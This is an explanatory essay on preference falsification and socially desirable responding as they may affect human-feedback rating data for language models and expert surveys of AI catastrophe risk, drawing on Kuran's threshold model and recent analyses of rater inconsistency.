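# Preference Falsification in Human Feedback Data and Expert Surveys of AI Risk

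## Rater labels, AI risk surveys and the gap between private and stated answers

Preference falsification is stating a preference that differs from one's private preference because of the social or material consequences that honesty might bring. The economist and political scientist Timur Kuran introduced the term in 1987 to explain how a policy that most people dislike can still look popular. For example, a parent might praise a school curriculum at a public meeting while wishing the school would drop it. Counting stated opinions then gives a wrong picture of private ones.

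People who build and study artificial intelligence collect stated opinions in at least two ways. Companies pay workers to compare the outputs of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and use those judgements to train the models. Survey teams ask AI researchers how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, and journalists and campaigners cite the answers. Both practices depend on people saying what they actually think, and there are reasons why some might not.

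### How ratings shape a model

For some kinds of training, developers can check a model's output, for example by comparing a solution to an equation with the correct answer or by running a program's tests. There is no such check for much of what people want from a chatbot. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert says developers fall back on preferences in these cases, such as which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. The usual method for training on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps.

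In the first step, raters (people paid to judge model outputs) see two responses to the same prompt and record which is better as a preference label. Developers ask for comparisons because a person can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to write either. In early work on Claude, Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters had to favor one response. Other scales allow a tie, which lets raters avoid taking sides.

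In the second step, developers use the labels to fit a reward model, a separate model that predicts which outputs raters will prefer. The standard tool is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response gets a numerical score, r, and the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

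P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's probability to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it until its scores make the recorded labels as probable as possible. According to Lambert, almost all developers first reduce graded judgements to "chosen" and "rejected", so a reluctant choice counts as much as an emphatic one.

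In the third step, the language model produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Raters don't have to look at these responses because their labels have already been used to train the reward model. The formula does not distinguish between labels that raters meant and labels they thought it prudent to give.

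In many comparisons, raters have no reason to hide their preferences. Lambert shows two poems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o wrote in February 2025 when asked for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One uses neat rhyming couplets, while the other has looser lines and plays on the fish's three-second memory. A rater may find the choice difficult or make it carelessly, but a supervisor won't think less of them for preferring either poem.

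Suppose instead that the prompt asks whether a country should admit fewer immigrants, and that one response argues for restriction and the other against it. A rater might privately find the first better argued but pick the second, expecting a reviewer at the labelling firm to take a preference for the first as a sign of prejudice. The resulting label would look the same as a sincere one. Under a different employer, or in a different country, the pressure could run the other way. How often raters do this is an empirical question.

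The raters' instructions make such labels even harder to interpret. Raters work from detailed instructions that the AI company and its labelling vendor agree on and outsiders seldom see. OpenAI did release its instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, but they later became unavailable to the public until Lambert recovered a copy. Lambert lists it as an open question whether raters follow their instructions or their own values, and whether judgements people make at work carry over to the model's users. Because companies keep most of the process closed, outside researchers cannot trace a model's behaviour back through the labels to the instructions.

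### What an AI risk survey asks

Expert surveys of AI risk ask researchers how AI will develop and how badly it might go. A prominent example is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports its 2023 round. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in the previous year at six leading AI conferences and journals. Of these, 2,778 (15%) took part, making this the largest survey of AI researchers up to then.

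Some questions were about timing, such as when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others were about consequences, including one that began "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction" and also covered equally severe and permanent disempowerment of humanity. Some respondents saw a version limited to the next 100 years, and others saw one about humans failing to control advanced AI. The organisers assigned the versions at random to see how much the wording mattered. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version. In a separate question, the organisers asked every respondent to divide 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

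There is no established method for calculating such a probability, as people who give estimates often admit. The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had recently put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 20%, but Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, quotes him as saying that anyone who offers such an estimate is "really just making a wild guess". Grace and colleagues are only slightly more hopeful about their own respondents, noting that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting and that seemingly minor changes in wording can shift their answers considerably.

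In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who has led every round, gives two reasons for collecting the numbers. First, governments cannot avoid guessing how the future will turn out, because any decision to hurry a technology along or regulate it carefully depends on such a guess. The guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is deciding. Second, commentators have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about human extinction. That would reassure the public if it were true, but a survey in which thousands of researchers give the possibility real weight shows that it isn't.

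The probabilities need to be roughly accurate to guide policy, but they only need to be reported sincerely to refute the claim that nobody in the field is worried, since a researcher who is badly wrong about the risk can still be telling the truth about being worried. Misreporting therefore does its most direct damage to the probabilities' use as evidence that researchers are worried.

"P(doom)", shorthand for a person's best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, now appears often in public argument and in ordinary news coverage. The estimates Scribner collects include 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, about 20% from Elon Musk, and 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. A single employee's estimate can become national news, as in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

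Sceptics also cite surveys. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* draws on a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers and answers the question in its title with "our survey suggests not". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* relays an objection to the whole exercise, that speculation about future disasters draws attention away from the harm AI already does through discrimination, loss of privacy and weakened labour rights. Both camps claim to know what researchers think, so it matters whether researchers answer surveys candidly.

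### Where the terms come from

Kuran's 1987 article, "Chameleon Voters and Public Choice", was about politics, and so was most of the 1995 book that developed the idea, *Private Truths, Public Lies*. The book separates private opinion, the spread of preferences people actually hold, from public opinion, the spread of preferences they express to others. A gap between the two can reinforce itself. If a vocal minority shames the supporters of a reform, a few supporters will pretend to be content with the status quo. Their pretence makes the reform look less popular than it is, which gives the remaining supporters more reason to keep quiet. A clear majority can end up favouring the reform in private while an equally clear majority opposes it in public. Kuran also built a formal model of how each person weighs the discomfort of pretending against the consequences of speaking out.

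Preferences usually rest on beliefs, so a person who fakes a preference may also have to fake the beliefs behind it. Someone pretending to favour trade quotas, for example, will sound more convincing if they also claim to believe that quotas do some good. Kuran called this knowledge falsification: misreporting what one knows or believes, under the same kinds of pressure. In the book it mostly serves to support a false preference, but it can be considered separately. It better describes what might go wrong in an AI risk survey, because respondents who give a probability of extinction are stating a belief about the world rather than a preference. A researcher at an AI company who privately puts the figure at 20% might write 2% to avoid seeming alarmist. A researcher whose colleagues take the danger for granted might give a higher figure than they privately believe. Both would be falsifying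 knowledge, and their errors would push the survey's average in opposite directions.

The division between raters who report preferences and experts who report beliefs is only approximate. A rater who has to choose the more accurate of two answers is reporting a belief, and researchers are sometimes asked what they want. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The percentage alone doesn't show whether researchers have changed their minds or whether people who already held the view have come to feel safe expressing it.

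Psychologists working on personality tests had met a related problem decades before Kuran. When asked whether they are anxious or quarrelsome, some people shade their answers towards what sounds good. The psychologist Allen Edwards made an early scale to detect this, but he took its items from a clinical questionnaire, so a person who denied every symptom might be eager to look healthy or might simply be healthy. In 1960 Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe published a scale designed to avoid this ambiguity. Its 33 true-or-false statements about everyday conduct describe either admirable habits that hardly anyone keeps up all the time or small failings that nearly everyone has. A person who claims most of the habits and denies most of the failings is probably seeking approval.

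This line of research produced the term socially desirable responding, the tendency to give answers that make one look good by the standards of some audience. This tendency may affect a person's answers to many questions, whereas preference falsification is something a person does with a particular opinion. Crowne and Marlowe's statements draw on manners that the general public approves of. People in a machine learning laboratory may approve of cool scepticism about catastrophe, or in some laboratories of visible concern about it, and a scale built on everyday good behaviour could easily miss both.

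### Two very different groups of respondents

Researchers have no correct answers against which to check ratings or risk estimates. They can sometimes check people's claims to have voted against official turnout records, but no record shows which goldfish poem a rater really preferred, and nobody can score a probability of human extinction while the outcome is still open. Even knowing the outcome would not show whether a forecast was sincere, because a forecast can turn out to be accurate without being what the forecaster believed.

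The two groups otherwise have little in common. Raters are numerous and replaceable, and firms often pay them by the task. The AI company usually deals with a vendor rather than with the raters. Lambert describes a typical contract as worth around $500,000, with much of the early work discarded while the buyer decides what it wants. Because a wrong guess can mean rejected work or a lost assignment, a rater has an obvious motive to guess which answer the buyer wants, and less motive to defend an unusual opinion about immigration.

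AI researchers are far fewer than raters, and their colleagues know them by name. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI paid each participant $50, which is unlikely to sway what anyone says about AI risk, but concern for their reputation or for a job at an AI company might. Grace and colleagues release their data in anonymised form, so a survey answer exposes a researcher much less than an interview does. Still, the invitations went to researchers' own email addresses, and a nervous respondent has to trust the organisers to keep names and answers apart.

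Researchers need to know how large the distortion is among raters and AI experts, how to detect it when the true answers are unavailable, and which ways of asking reduce it. Few have measured any of this directly in either group. Most of the figures come from surveys on other sensitive subjects, and it is uncertain how well they apply to AI.

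## What counts as falsification and what only resembles it

A rater who hides an opinion and a rater who clicks at random can give the same label. Telling them apart requires a stricter definition of falsification than "saying something you don't think". Kuran describes a private preference as what a person "would express in the absence of social pressures" (*Private Truths, Public Lies*, quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*).

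Spelling out Kuran's definition of falsification gives four conditions. A person has falsified an answer if:

1. they have a private answer to the question;
2. they report a different one;
3. they do so because of the consequences they expect honesty to bring; and
4. they would report the private answer if they had credible privacy.

The consequences can be imaginary. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Kuran spoke of "perceived social pressures", and a rater who wrongly believes that the labelling firm drops lenient reviewers is responding to such a pressure. Privacy has to protect the person from whoever could reward or punish them. Hiding a rater's name from the AI company does little good if the labelling firm can still see each score and decides who gets more work. The person also has to believe the protection works, which is why the fourth condition includes the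 word "credible".

Economists often infer what people want from what they do, and Kuran (1990), in *Private and Public Preferences*, explains where this goes wrong. A person who joins a riot against the government would rather riot than not, but they may have no wish to change the government and may just think it dangerous to stay out. Similarly, a preference label shows that a rater chose to record response A over response B in the circumstances of the job, not necessarily that they think A is better.

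### Answers with other explanations

Some people answer without having an opinion. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes, and they aren't preference falsification because the person has no opinion to conceal. For example, a rater who has to score a chatbot's reply to "hello" out of 100 may have no view about it and move the slider somewhere because the task won't continue until they do.

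Other people have constructed preferences, meaning that they form an opinion only when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. Suppose a chatbot declines to say whether a celebrity is a good role model. A rater might sincerely approve today because the refusal seems fair, then sincerely disapprove next week because it seems evasive.

Inattention can also make the recorded answer differ from the private one. A rater with a clear preference may press the wrong button or skip the second half of a long response, but fear of the consequences doesn't cause these errors. Privacy wouldn't prevent them, and it could lead to more of them if the rater was only paying attention because someone might check.

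Answers meant to please the researcher are harder to classify. A participant who guesses what a study is meant to find may give that answer to be helpful, and may do so just as readily when anonymous. Experimenters can test for this by hinting at the result they expect. But a participant who wants the researcher's approval, and would answer differently in private, is falsifying their preferences.

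People who stay silent aren't falsifying their preferences, because they report nothing false. If AI researchers who share an opinion tend to ignore a survey invitation, the results may still be distorted, but the distortion comes from who answered.

The privacy condition matters most for strategic answers. Voters sometimes pick their second choice in a secret ballot because their favourite can't win. Similarly, a rater might give a decent response the lowest possible score to push the model away from a style they dislike. The rater meets the first three conditions because they expect an honest score to have a consequence they don't want, a weaker effect on the model. But they would give the same score in complete privacy, because they are trying to change the model and don't care what anyone thinks of them.

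### Impression management and self-deception

Crowne and Marlowe's scale and others like it don't show whether people believe the flattering descriptions they give of themselves. In *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* (1984), the psychologist Delroy Paulhus argued that such scales pick up both impression management, which is deliberately presenting oneself in a good light to others, and self-deception, which is holding and sincerely reporting an overly favourable view of oneself.

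Paulhus tested this division on 511 undergraduates using factor analysis, which identifies measures that rise and fall together. The common desirability scales, including Crowne and Marlowe's, fell into two main groups that matched the two components. A rival account from 1978, which separated claiming good qualities from denying bad ones, fitted the data less well.

Another study in the same article compared scores from anonymous answers with scores from public ones. Scores on the scales most closely tied to impression management rose the most in public. Paulhus recommended that personality researchers correct for impression management but not for self-deception.

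Privacy reduces impression management by removing the audience, but it can't remove self-deception, because self-deceived respondents believe their own answers. Suppose an AI researcher finds it hard to work on a technology that might kill everyone, and has gradually come to dwell on the reasons it won't. They put the risk at 2% in the survey and would write the same number in a diary. Their estimate may be badly biased, but they aren't falsifying it, because they have no different private answer.

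Conscious and unconscious distortion are not always easy to tell apart. In later experiments, psychologists asked students to answer as an ideal job applicant would, and the results did not divide neatly into the two kinds. For surveys, the practical difference is whether respondents change their answers when they have no audience.

### Five cases

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether their business plan is good, and it bluntly says no. A rater finds the answer useful but marks it as harmful because the guidelines count discouraging language as harm. If the question was whether the response is harmful under the guidelines, the rater has answered truthfully. But if the rater was asked for their own view and copied the guidelines for fear of losing work, they have falsified their preference. A developer who takes the truthful label as evidence of what ordinary people find harmful can still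 be misled, through no fault of the rater.

Another rater sees nothing wrong with a mild joke about religion and would privately give it a harm score of 20 out of 100. They give it 80 because they have heard that reviewers audit low scores but not high ones. This meets all four conditions, even if the rumour about the audits is false.

Suppose an AI researcher answers 5% to a survey question about extinction but tells friends 30%. The survey answer may be knowledge falsification, but so may the answer to friends, since 30% may be the comfortable thing to say if they all work on AI safety. The answers may also differ because the friends asked a looser question, such as whether AI will "go badly". We could tell only by knowing what figure the researcher would give if neither audience could see it. If that figure were 15%, and the questions were the same, the researcher would have falsified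 both answers, understating the risk in the survey and overstating it to friends.

Suppose a different researcher joins a company where nobody takes the risk seriously, and over a year their estimate falls from 20% to 5%. They give the new figure to everyone, including their spouse. Social pressure may well have caused the change, either by exposing them to good arguments or by making the old view tiresome to defend. But they sincerely believe the new figure, though possibly with some self-deception, so the survey has recorded their opinion correctly.

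Finally, a rater who has to choose between two accounts of an unfamiliar border dispute might pick the one an employer seems more likely to approve of. Pressure determined the label, but the rater had no private opinion to misreport. With full privacy, they might have chosen at random. A developer would still have reason to worry about such labels because they are all biased in the same direction, but promising the rater privacy would not reveal a hidden opinion.

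### Inconsistent ratings in two AI datasets

To study how often raters have a private answer at all, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two public datasets for raters who contradict themselves. In their paper, *Position*, they argue that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues paid 1,500 people £9 an hour to talk to 21 language models. They asked participants to hold some conversations about their values, some about controversial subjects and some about anything they liked. At the start of each conversation, participants saw responses from up to four models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a response good, and they released the ratings under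 pseudonyms.

The other dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains harm ratings from 100 people, who each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked 0 and a request for help with trafficking children marked 100. Participants placed everything else by their own values. They judged users' requests and never saw a model's response, so their ratings are closer to the data a developer might use to train a safety filter, and are not preference labels in the strict sense.

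Participants in both studies probably had less reason to falsify their preferences than a vendor's raters do, because they had no company rubric to satisfy. But they were still paid crowdworkers, and some may have worried that their work would be rejected.

To find near-repeats, Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM, which contains exact repeats, and at least 0.7 in PluriHarms, which doesn't. They counted a similar pair as inconsistent if the same person's scores for the two prompts differed by 15 points or more.

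By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also calculated each rater's inconsistency rate. The median was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms, which they take as evidence that inconsistency is routine and can't be blamed on a few careless people.

Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had both the same prompt and the same response. In the other 71, the rater may have had a good reason to give different scores. The inconsistency rate also depends heavily on which pairs are included. An appendix to the paper reports a rate of 54.9% for a much larger pool of PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold.

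#### The 44 exact repeats

When the model also had to be the same, 44 cases remained in which one person's scores for the same response differed by at least 15 points. The average gap was 35 points, and the largest was 90. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by hand, considering the type of content, the quality of the response, the size of the gap, whether reasonable criteria could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference in that case.

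| Classification | Cases | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 points | A routine reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 points | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as confusion about the task | 4 (9%) | 31.0 points | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
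| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 points | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

The 57% is a share of 44 inconsistent cases, in a dataset with more than 68,000 scored responses. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general, and that other researchers might sort the cases differently. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries ended up as non-attitudes, which is unsurprising because the sorting depended partly on whether anyone could care about the content.

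The setting may also explain some of the gaps. PRISM participants rated each response alongside others, so a plain greeting might reasonably score lower beside a warmer one. Inattention could explain other gaps, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and vary with content and wording in ways that carelessness alone wouldn't explain.

#### Changes of wording

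PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so the researchers looked at sensitivity to wording instead. They found seven pairs of prompts that met their similarity threshold. They judged that three pairs made the same request in different words, and that in the other four, one prompt was clearly more harmful.

For the three pairs of equivalent requests, the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. For the other four pairs, the scores reversed the expected order by more than 15 points in 7.9% of cases.

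A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and some of the decisions are debatable. In one pair, about finding security flaws in an app, the first prompt asks how a researcher would do it "without exploiting them", while the second asks for detailed steps. A careful rater could see more danger in the second, but that does not easily explain why one rater gave the first 93 and the second 12.

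#### The 13-point gap and the flipped labels

For their most striking results, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of inconsistency. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, and for each rater and theme calculated:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of the same number of that rater's scores drawn at random

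If a rater's scores for privacy prompts have a variance of 300, and random sets of their scores have an average variance of 600, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores within a theme are no more alike than scores picked at random. Most raters had an average ratio below 1, so their scores had some structure.

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and their average harm score was −0.65. If inconsistency were only random noise, there would be no obvious reason for less consistent raters to give lower harm scores.

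The paper's abstract describes the 13 points as the shift from filtering out inconsistent raters, but they are the difference between the two halves. Dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much. The ratio also doesn't measure whether a rater would give the same score twice. Each theme can contain both mild and serious requests, so a rater who gives every prompt about children a high score will look more consistent than one who separates innocent questions from dangerous ones, even if both would give exactly the same scores the next day.

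Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated small rating teams. For each prompt they repeatedly drew five raters and recorded whether a majority scored it above 50, the midpoint. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts, but the counts in their appendix suggest a lower figure. When they drew only from the consistent half, 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%) differed from those produced by drawing from everyone. When they drew only from the inconsistent half, 11 did. Adding the two counts gives 18.7%, which may be where the reported 18.6% came from.

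Even 11% would matter to a developer who relies on five raters per prompt. But PluriHarms deliberately includes many borderline prompts, which are the easiest to flip, so a smaller share would probably flip in a more ordinary set.

Ghafouri and colleagues could not use age, education, politics or personality to predict which raters would be inconsistent, which rules out simple screening. They did not train a reward model to test whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent raters would improve it, and they say the question remains open.

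### Why consistent ratings can still be insincere

These tests look for people whose answers change when they shouldn't, but someone who falsifies their answers may give the same ones every time. A rater who privately gives the religious joke 20 but reports 80 will have the same reason to report 80 if the joke comes up again next month, and will recognise it even if someone rewords it. They may be more consistent than a sincere colleague who gives it 35 one day and 55 the next, because they only have to remember which answer is safe.

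Ghafouri and colleagues recognise a similar limit. They note that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check while measuring something other than what the developer intended, so consistency is necessary for a valid rating but not sufficient. Their paper doesn't discuss falsification. They count a rating as a genuine preference, fit for training, if it is stable over time and unaffected by wording, so the 80 for the joke would qualify.

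Filtering could therefore increase the share of raters who falsify. Suppose 20 out of 100 raters always give the approved answer to a sensitive question without believing it. The other 80 are sincere, but 30 of those 80 waver. A consistency filter removes the 30 who waver and keeps the 20 who falsify. The share who falsify rises from 20% to about 29%, even though the dataset looks cleaner.

The link between consistency and severity in PluriHarms may or may not reflect falsification. People with settled views may tend to see more harm in these prompts, or some participants may have given high harm scores throughout because they thought it made them look responsible. We can't tell which from the ratings, because Li and colleagues collected them all under the same conditions. To detect falsification, researchers would have to keep the question the same while changing who can see the answer or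 what the person stands to lose by it.

### When there is no private answer to hide

Some survey research raises a more basic doubt. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, the political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that, on several issues, people's answers to the same policy question at different times were only weakly related. Many respondents seemed to be answering almost at random.

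John Zaller, another political scientist, argued in 1992 that people hold a mixture of considerations on most political subjects and answer from whichever ones are prominent at the moment. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued more broadly in 1995 that people often form their preferences while answering. In experiments that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, people would choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had rejected. This is a problem for AI developers, who collect both comparisons and numerical scores and treat them as measures of the same preference.

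If people work out their answers on the spot, they may have no hidden opinion to reveal in private. This objection is strongest for routine rating tasks, since few people have a settled view on whether a chatbot's remark about a rapper deserves 60 or 80. It also applies to some extent to AI researchers, whose estimates of extinction risk in the survey by Grace and colleagues shifted with the wording of the question.

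Kuran's definition doesn't avoid the problem, because almost anyone would give some answer if asked in private. If a rater would privately say 40 on Monday and 75 on Tuesday, it makes little sense to call a public 60 false. The first of the four conditions therefore has to require a reasonably stable private answer, which limits the concept to questions on which people have one. Many people have stable opinions about abortion, immigration or the existence of God, and raters encounter all three. Reward models may also depend on many judgements about tone and phrasing, where falsification is hardly possible because nobody has a stable opinion.

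A private answer can be stable without being exact. An AI researcher may be unable to choose between 10% and 25% but quite sure that the risk is above 1%. If they write 0.1% to avoid ridicule, they have falsified their answer, because every figure they privately consider reasonable is higher. If they write 10% when they were leaning towards 15%, there is little point in asking whether they were sincere.

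Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks response A in 75% of settings has a real, if weak, preference for it. Suppose that raters choose A 75% of the time in private and 40% of the time when a supervisor can see. Some may be hiding what they think. Others may think of different considerations when observed, such as how a joke would sound to someone else, and sincerely reach a different judgement. Asking the same people more than once in each setting would help to distinguish these cases. If their answers are stable in private and change only when someone is watching, falsification becomes the more likely explanation.

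## Why people misreport, and how stated opinion can shift suddenly

Suppose a researcher at an AI company privately thinks that AI development should slow down, and colleagues ask about it over lunch. Three things can influence the answer. The researcher may care about the outcome, and speaking up might help bring a slowdown about. They care what their colleagues will think of them. They also get some satisfaction from saying what they believe, or feel some discomfort if they don't.

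The outcome usually matters least, because one remark over lunch won't slow down an industry. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, an article on why revolutions take people by surprise, leaves it out of the calculation for this reason. That leaves two terms:

value of stating a view = reputation gained by stating it + satisfaction of being honest

The economist Gordon Tullock's earlier theory left out honesty as a motive, so people in it change sides as soon as they benefit from doing so. Kuran included honesty to explain why, as the Shah of Iran was losing power in 1978, some of his supporters soon joined the opposition while others held out at great personal risk. Those who privately preferred the Shah most strongly had the most to lose by pretending otherwise.

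Raters face a similar choice. One preference label among many thousands barely affects a model, so a rater who wants blunter chatbots gains little by voting for bluntness, apart from the satisfaction of being honest. The fear of losing work can easily outweigh that satisfaction.

### How thresholds arise

Reputation depends on what everyone else is saying. In Kuran's model each side rewards its own supporters, for instance with companionship, and a bigger side has more to offer. Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose that a share S of a laboratory openly favours a slowdown. Saying the same earns a researcher 10 × S points of goodwill, and saying the opposite earns 10 × (1 − S). Our researcher, who privately favours a slowdown, also loses 4 points of self-respect by denying it. They will speak honestly once

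10 × S ≥ 10 × (1 − S) − 4

which happens when S reaches 30%. This is the researcher's threshold, the share of people who must speak before they will. A colleague who would lose 8 points by lying has a threshold of 10%, and one who would lose 10 or more speaks whatever the others do.

People who privately oppose a slowdown have thresholds too. If claiming to favour a slowdown would lower their self-respect by 4 points, they will claim it once 70% of the laboratory already has. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* defines a threshold as the point where the benefits of joining in start to outweigh the drawbacks for a person. A threshold describes what someone is ready to do, and people with different private opinions can act the same way.

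### Ten people, one change

Kuran applied the theory to the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991). A group of ten people is enough to show how it works. Suppose their thresholds are those in the first row of this table:

| Thresholds (%) | People who speak |
|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 1 |
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 9 |
| 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 2 |

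The first of the ten people always speaks, so 10% of the group has spoken. Everyone else has a higher threshold and keeps quiet. Then the second person has an infuriating meeting with management, and their threshold falls from 20% to 10%. They speak, raising the total to 20%, which is enough for the third person to speak. That raises it to 30%, which is enough for the fourth, and so on until nine people have spoken. In the last row, the third person's threshold is slightly higher, so only two people speak.

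With the goodwill points used above, people with thresholds below 50% privately favour a slowdown, and people with thresholds above 50% privately oppose one. Five of the ten therefore favour it, four oppose it and one is indifferent. A poll of stated opinion would show support rising from 10% to 90% while private support stayed at 50%. The 10% figure is too low because four supporters hide their view, and the 90% figure is too high because three opponents and the indifferent person also claim to support a slowdown.

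A cascade can also start without anyone coming to feel more strongly, as the second person did. If everyone in the original group wrongly believed that two people had already spoken, both people with thresholds of 20% would speak up, and the same nine would end up speaking openly. Kuran makes the same point about revolutions, arguing that publicity about how many people are pretending can start one, provided enough of them are already close to speaking.

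Private discontent can also build up with no visible effect. In one of Kuran's examples, a fifth of the population (weighted by influence) wants the most radical change possible, yet the government still has unanimous public support. He measures this hidden instability by subtracting the jump in expected support needed to start a revolution from the size of the shift the revolution would produce. Two populations that look equally loyal can therefore have different scores. If a jump of 20 percentage points would carry the opposition from 0% to 100%, the score is 0.8. If it takes a jump of 50 points to carry the opposition from 0% to 80%, the score is 0.3.

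A jump between two rounds of an AI risk survey therefore doesn't by itself show that researchers have changed their minds. Confidential answers should be less vulnerable to social pressure than remarks at lunch. Raters who work separately and can't see one another's labels won't set off a cascade of this kind, but their labels could still all shift at once if the labelling firm changed what it rewards.

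### Why silence lasts

People have to guess how many others would join them in speaking out, and they guess badly when others stay silent. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group misjudge what most other members privately think. The psychologist Floyd Allport described the idea in 1924, and Richard Schanck first used its present name in 1932.

In the original group of ten, five people privately favour a slowdown but only one says so. If the four silent supporters believe what everyone says, each concludes that they have one ally, when they actually have four. By staying quiet, each of them also misleads the other three.

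Correcting these guesses may not be enough. Employees might all suspect that their colleagues are pretending and still wait for someone else to speak, because whoever speaks first takes the most blame. They may need common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about the shared opinion, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Each person can then expect others to speak up too.

In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students were filling out questionnaires when smoke began to enter the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those sitting with two actors who ignored it. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has compared people who see signs of danger in AI to these students. In his view, nobody wants to look panicky, and he expects no event that will make it socially acceptable to express alarm.

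In a reply to Yudkowsky, AI Impacts accepts that people probably show less fear when others are watching but doubts that this stops them from acting. As evidence accumulates, a few people risk embarrassment early, which makes it easier for the next few. Concern can then rise gradually without any single event triggering it. The threshold model also allows for this, because opinion can shift gradually or suddenly depending on how the thresholds are distributed.

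AI Impacts also suggests that it helps a worried person to have something to cite besides their own judgement, such as a survey in which the median AI researcher gives a 5% chance of catastrophe. If so, publishing one AI risk survey could make researchers more willing to admit concern in the next.

### Predicting which way answers will lean

The direction of misreporting depends on whose reaction a respondent has in mind. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, call their account of this social reference theory. Sensitivity bias is the difference between the average direct answer to a sensitive question and the average true answer. They argue that it arises for a given respondent only if the respondent:

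1. has an audience in mind, which may be themselves;
2. believes this audience can learn the answer, at least approximately;
3. has a belief about which answer the audience prefers; and
4. expects a social, financial or physical cost from giving a different one.

If any of these is missing, a direct question may work well enough. Surveys in the Philippines, for example, seem to find little reluctance to admit to selling votes. One suggested reason is that the authorities rarely enforce the law against it, so people don't expect to be punished for admitting it. The theory also covers self-deception, which Kuran's definition of falsification leaves out, because the audience can be the respondent themselves.

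The following table applies the checklist to four invented cases from AI. The last column gives predictions, which someone would still have to test.

| Respondent | Audience and its presumed preference | Can it learn the answer? | Expected cost | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater scoring a joke about religion | Reviewer who prefers high harm scores | Yes | Less work | Harm overstated |
| Researcher at a company that plays down AI risk, in a confidential survey | Managers who prefer a low figure | Only through a leak | Slower promotion | Risk understated slightly, or not at all |
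| AI safety researcher in a press interview | Colleagues who prefer a high figure | Yes | Loss of standing | Risk overstated |
| Retired academic in a confidential survey | Nobody in particular | No | None | None |

The checklist is more useful than a general warning that people like to look good, because it can predict that people answering the same question will misreport in opposite directions. If half the researchers in a survey are company staff and half are academics, and one group understates the risk by ten points while the other overstates it by ten, the overall average will be correct. But the difference between the two groups will be off by twenty points.

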